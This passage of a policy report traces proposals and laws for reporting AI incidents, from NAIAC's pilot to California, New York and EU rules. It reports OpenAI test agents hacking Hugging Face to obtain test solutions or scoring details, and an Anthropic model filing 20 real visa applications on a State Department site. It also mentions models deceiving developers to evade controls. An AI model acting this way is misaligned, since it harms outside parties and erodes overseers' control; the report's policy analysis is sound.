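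AI agents carried out the break-in and it harmed an outside company, so it meets two parts of NAIAC's definition. It may not meet the "post-deployment" part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents as internal, and OpenAI was testing them at the time. "Post-deployment" more naturally refers to systems that a company has released or adopted for practical work, though one could argue that OpenAI had put the agents to use by running them at all. On the narrower reading, NAIAC's pilot would not have covered the break-in.

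Gailmard and colleagues' proposal would have the same problem, because it is also for a post-deployment system, even though the break-in is severe enough for their list of compulsory reports. Wei and Heim's working definition does not require the AI system to have been deployed. They set aside security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but this break-in was carried out by an AI system against an outsider, which is closer to what they call a safety incident.

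As the developer, OpenAI would be the obvious party to report the break-in, and it did disclose it publicly. Hugging Face, the victim, did not develop, deploy or use the agents, so it might not be able to report under NAIAC's list, but it could report through Dixon and Frase's citizen channel.

The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be a natural recipient. But a breach report usually covers what the intruder reached and how to repair the damage, while an AI safety agency would also need to know why the agents attacked. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's account that the agents attacked to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. That difference could affect how a developer redesigns its training or tests, and an initial company report might not have revealed it.

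METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. METR says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents and that METR itself has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. A reporting rule could cover the Hugging Face attack by applying whenever an AI system harms someone outside the developer, even if the developer has not released the system. That rule would not cover incidents that a company contained internally, so those would need a channel for near misses.

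Dixon and Frase give the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew after it reportedly gave advice that could harm the people it was meant to help. Tessa was clearly in use, and the association, the developer or a user could have reported the incident under NAIAC's proposal.

But suppose a user followed the advice and relapsed. The illness, stress or advice from someone else might have caused the relapse, and the conversation alone could not show whether the chatbot's advice did. On a strict reading of "stemming from", the agency would have to reject the report, but under the medical meaning of "adverse event" it would accept it. If nobody relapsed, the bad advice would be a near miss, which NAIAC's wording does not cover.

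To investigate, the agency would need the conversation, the version of the chatbot and some idea of how many people had received similar advice.

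## What came of the recommendation

The federal government has not run the pilot. In early December 2026 it still had no general system for collecting reports of harm from AI, although officials were designing a way for AI developers to report incidents, and a House committee had approved a voluntary database of AI flaws. A few later works cite NAIAC or share an author with it. Most later proposals only resemble its recommendation. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the idea could have come directly from the reporting systems for drugs and aviation.

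### NAIAC's account of its influence

In the *Year-Two Insights Report* of May 2024, NAIAC matched nine pieces of its advice with steps the Biden administration had taken, such as requiring a chief AI officer in each federal agency. All nine came from the committee's first-year report, published six months before it recommended adverse event reporting.

Timing explains much of the omission, since most of the steps were in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed before the committee made its recommendation. But the list also includes a March 2024 memo from the White House budget office, and the committee did not claim that the memo had adopted its reporting idea.

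The committee marked only one of its second-year recommendations as implemented, its December 2023 call for an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. NIST had already launched the institute that November, so "implemented" seems to mean that the government's actions matched the advice, whether or not the advice prompted them. In a separate summary of its impact, the committee named eight ideas that the executive order had put into practice, and adverse event reporting was not one of them.

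The committee didn't push for the reporting pilot either. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety, also from May, called for more research into AI's harms but did not mention the pilot, which was meant to supply evidence of those harms. It gave examples of safety practices the government could use immediately: impact assessments, real-world testing, public participation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

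### The committee since January 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, the committee voted for a draft list of ten AI priorities, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. The draft's summary of proposed solutions does not include the reporting pilot, which was no longer among the committee's main priorities. Under international governance, however, NAIAC (2025) proposed a global network of "AI Lead Response Teams" to report on and mitigate AI incidents, a new form of the rapid response team from October 2023. The committee voted to finalise the report that March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025).

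NAIAC still exists in law, but in July 2026 it was in no position to campaign for the pilot it had recommended. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it earlier, and it provides for at least two meetings a year. But the committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings and directed people to email for a list of current members. NIST was still seeking nominations, and its call for candidates said that members might have to advise on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan.

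### Citations and shared authors

The recommendation's clearest trace is in research, where Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites it. The citation shows that researchers read the recommendation, but not that any official acted on it.

Daniel Ho, the NAIAC member who co-wrote the 2025 Stanford paper, also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with Gailmard, Spence and many others. A working group convened by the state's governor published the report in June 2025. It supported adverse event reporting, and three months later California enacted a law that requires some AI developers to report serious incidents. The legislature praised the working group's principles in the law's opening findings.

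This is the most plausible route from the committee to a binding rule, but the link is through people rather than a document that lawmakers are known to have used. Ho may have brought the idea to NAIAC, in which case the California law and the committee's recommendation would share a source.

### Similar proposals in 2024

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, proposed something very close to the pilot. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* called for a national database of AI adverse incidents and a platform for receiving reports, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*. NTIA's fact sheet listed the database alongside registries of audits and high-risk AI deployments. The deployment registry would have helped analysts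 see where a system was used, but they would still have needed usage figures to calculate a rate of harm.

NTIA and NAIAC could easily have reached the same idea separately. NTIA began collecting public comments for its report in April 2023, seven months before NAIAC recommended the pilot. NTIA's staff did know NAIAC's work, because their discussion of AI evaluations quotes its first-year report. But the quotation is about how inconsistently organisations develop standards for trustworthy AI, not about incident reporting.

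In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues 2024), a plan for Congress to establish a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub. It opens with a laboratory that finds a dangerous new capability or a security weakness in its model, and a whistleblower who has nowhere to report. The hub would accept reports of "potentially hazardous incidents" as well as failures and accidents, whereas NAIAC's wording would exclude a danger that a developer discovered before release, however serious. In January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked Congress and the new administration for a reporting system, in its *Policy Recommendations*, but Congress has created neither that system nor the hub.

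Two bills took up parts of the idea in 2024. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure AI Act, which included a voluntary database of AI incidents and near misses. The more cautious House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), directed NIST to add AI to the National Vulnerability Database, a widely used catalogue of software security flaws, and to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed.

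The House Science Committee approved that bill on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, lists no later action. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### From incidents to flaws

According to the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the House bill's lead sponsor, other members included the bill in the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 proposals, in April 2026. That June, Ross offered the text of a new bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would go further by creating a national database.

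However, the database would hold flaws rather than adverse events. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A tester who found that a chatbot could be talked into recommending a dangerous diet could report a flaw before any user saw the advice. If a user followed such advice and became ill, that would be an adverse event, but the user might not know which flaw had caused it.

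The bill's provisions on incidents are much more tentative. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to consider a voluntary process for tracking incidents, and to assess whether tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NAIAC had wanted a pilot to start collecting reports. "Adverse events" appears in the bill only in a list of nine terms for the participants to define, along with "accidents", "hazards" and "catastrophes". NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

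The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. The bill then faced the same obstacle as its predecessor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of 17 September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees that summer had reached the floor. One of those bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

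Other bills address different parts of the problem. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June proposal to make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities. Because that duty would depend on what a model can do, it could apply before anything had gone wrong. In November, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). A review board can investigate why a known failure happened, but it still needs a way to learn of failures that haven't made the news.

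### The AI Action Plan and NIST's workshop

The Trump administration approached the subject through incident response, the work of containing a failure and recovering from it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine", and assigned NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and on equipment for response teams. This part of the plan does not establish a public channel for reporting incidents. Five months later, a representative of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that there was still no centralised database of AI incidents. She saw the plan as an opportunity to create one.

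NIST held a workshop on the task on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon's opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), divided incidents into two groups. In one, an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the other, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Their examples of the second kind included criminals using a model to help make a bioweapon and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm.

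That second definition is close to NAIAC's but broader in one respect, because it includes harm during development. It has the same weakness, since someone would have to show that the AI caused the harm. The slides suggest that NIST might cover only harms in areas such as national security and public safety, which could leave out a tenant whom a screening tool wrongly rejected.

NIST planned one set of updates on how organisations should respond to attacks on AI, and a separate set of recommendations on how they should respond to misuse and malfunction. NIST said on its workshop page that the discussions would inform future guidelines. The speakers included Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public.

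They also heard from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a government authority, typically from industry, with no mention of users. The Forum warned against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond. Both warnings are reasonable, though the two-stage reports that Wei and Heim suggest would address the concern about deadlines. The Forum runs its own channel for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, so it has a practical interest in keeping that exchange separate from legal reporting duties.

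### The White House process of October 2026

The administration moved towards reporting after an embarrassing case. During a test, Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

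As Hoefer recounts, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that AI companies had to report such incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. The task force formally met for the first time within days. It gave Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Defense Department, the job of designing a process through which AI laboratories would tell federal officials about hacks, breaches and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents, including those that occur during training.

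This is the closest the federal government has come to a general reporting system for AI, and it differs from NAIAC's pilot in almost every respect. AI laboratories would file the reports, and no role has been announced for hospitals, employers or the public. The process covers events during testing and training, which the committee's "post-deployment" wording probably excludes. The task force also described reporting as an obligation, but its announcement is not a statute and does not by itself create a penalty for failing to report.

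A defence official is a sensible person to tell when an AI agent has broken into another company's computers, but a much less obvious one to receive complaints about a benefits system that turns away eligible applicants. Those complaints would still have to go to whichever agency covers the sector, if there is one.

Hoefer traces the sequence to Anthropic's disclosure, not to earlier advice. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face three months before had already shown that a test could harm outsiders. Events like these are enough to explain why officials wanted reports from laboratories, even if the recommendation, made under the previous President, had no influence on them.

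### Binding duties in California, New York and the EU

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the federal government by putting reporting duties into law:

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
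| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
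| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

California's law is the closest to NAIAC's idea of an open channel. It requires the state's emergency services office to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Reporting is mandatory for developers and optional for deployers and users.

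Few events qualify, however. The law covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model, tampering with it, or a loss of control over it, as well as harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

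A user who relapsed after taking a chatbot's advice on eating disorders could find the California form, but the relapse would not be reportable under this definition. NAIAC's pilot would have been open to the report if the agency did not require proof that the chatbot caused the relapse. But the deception clause is broader than NAIAC's wording because it does not require actual harm. The form also has a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of its model.

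California exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, so outsiders will see general patterns but not individual cases. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York gives developers less time to report, and it also places the duty on the companies that make the most advanced models. A hospital or employer that uses one of those models does not have to report under either state's law.

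The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. That last category could include discrimination by a hiring tool, which the state laws leave out. The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as employers, to report any serious incident they identify to the provider and then to the authorities, but EU lawmakers postponed this duty.

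People harmed by AI in the EU can complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act. NAIAC's proposal is broader. It would let people report harm from an AI system without alleging that anyone broke the law, just as a patient can report a seizure to the FDA without alleging that the drug company did anything illegal.
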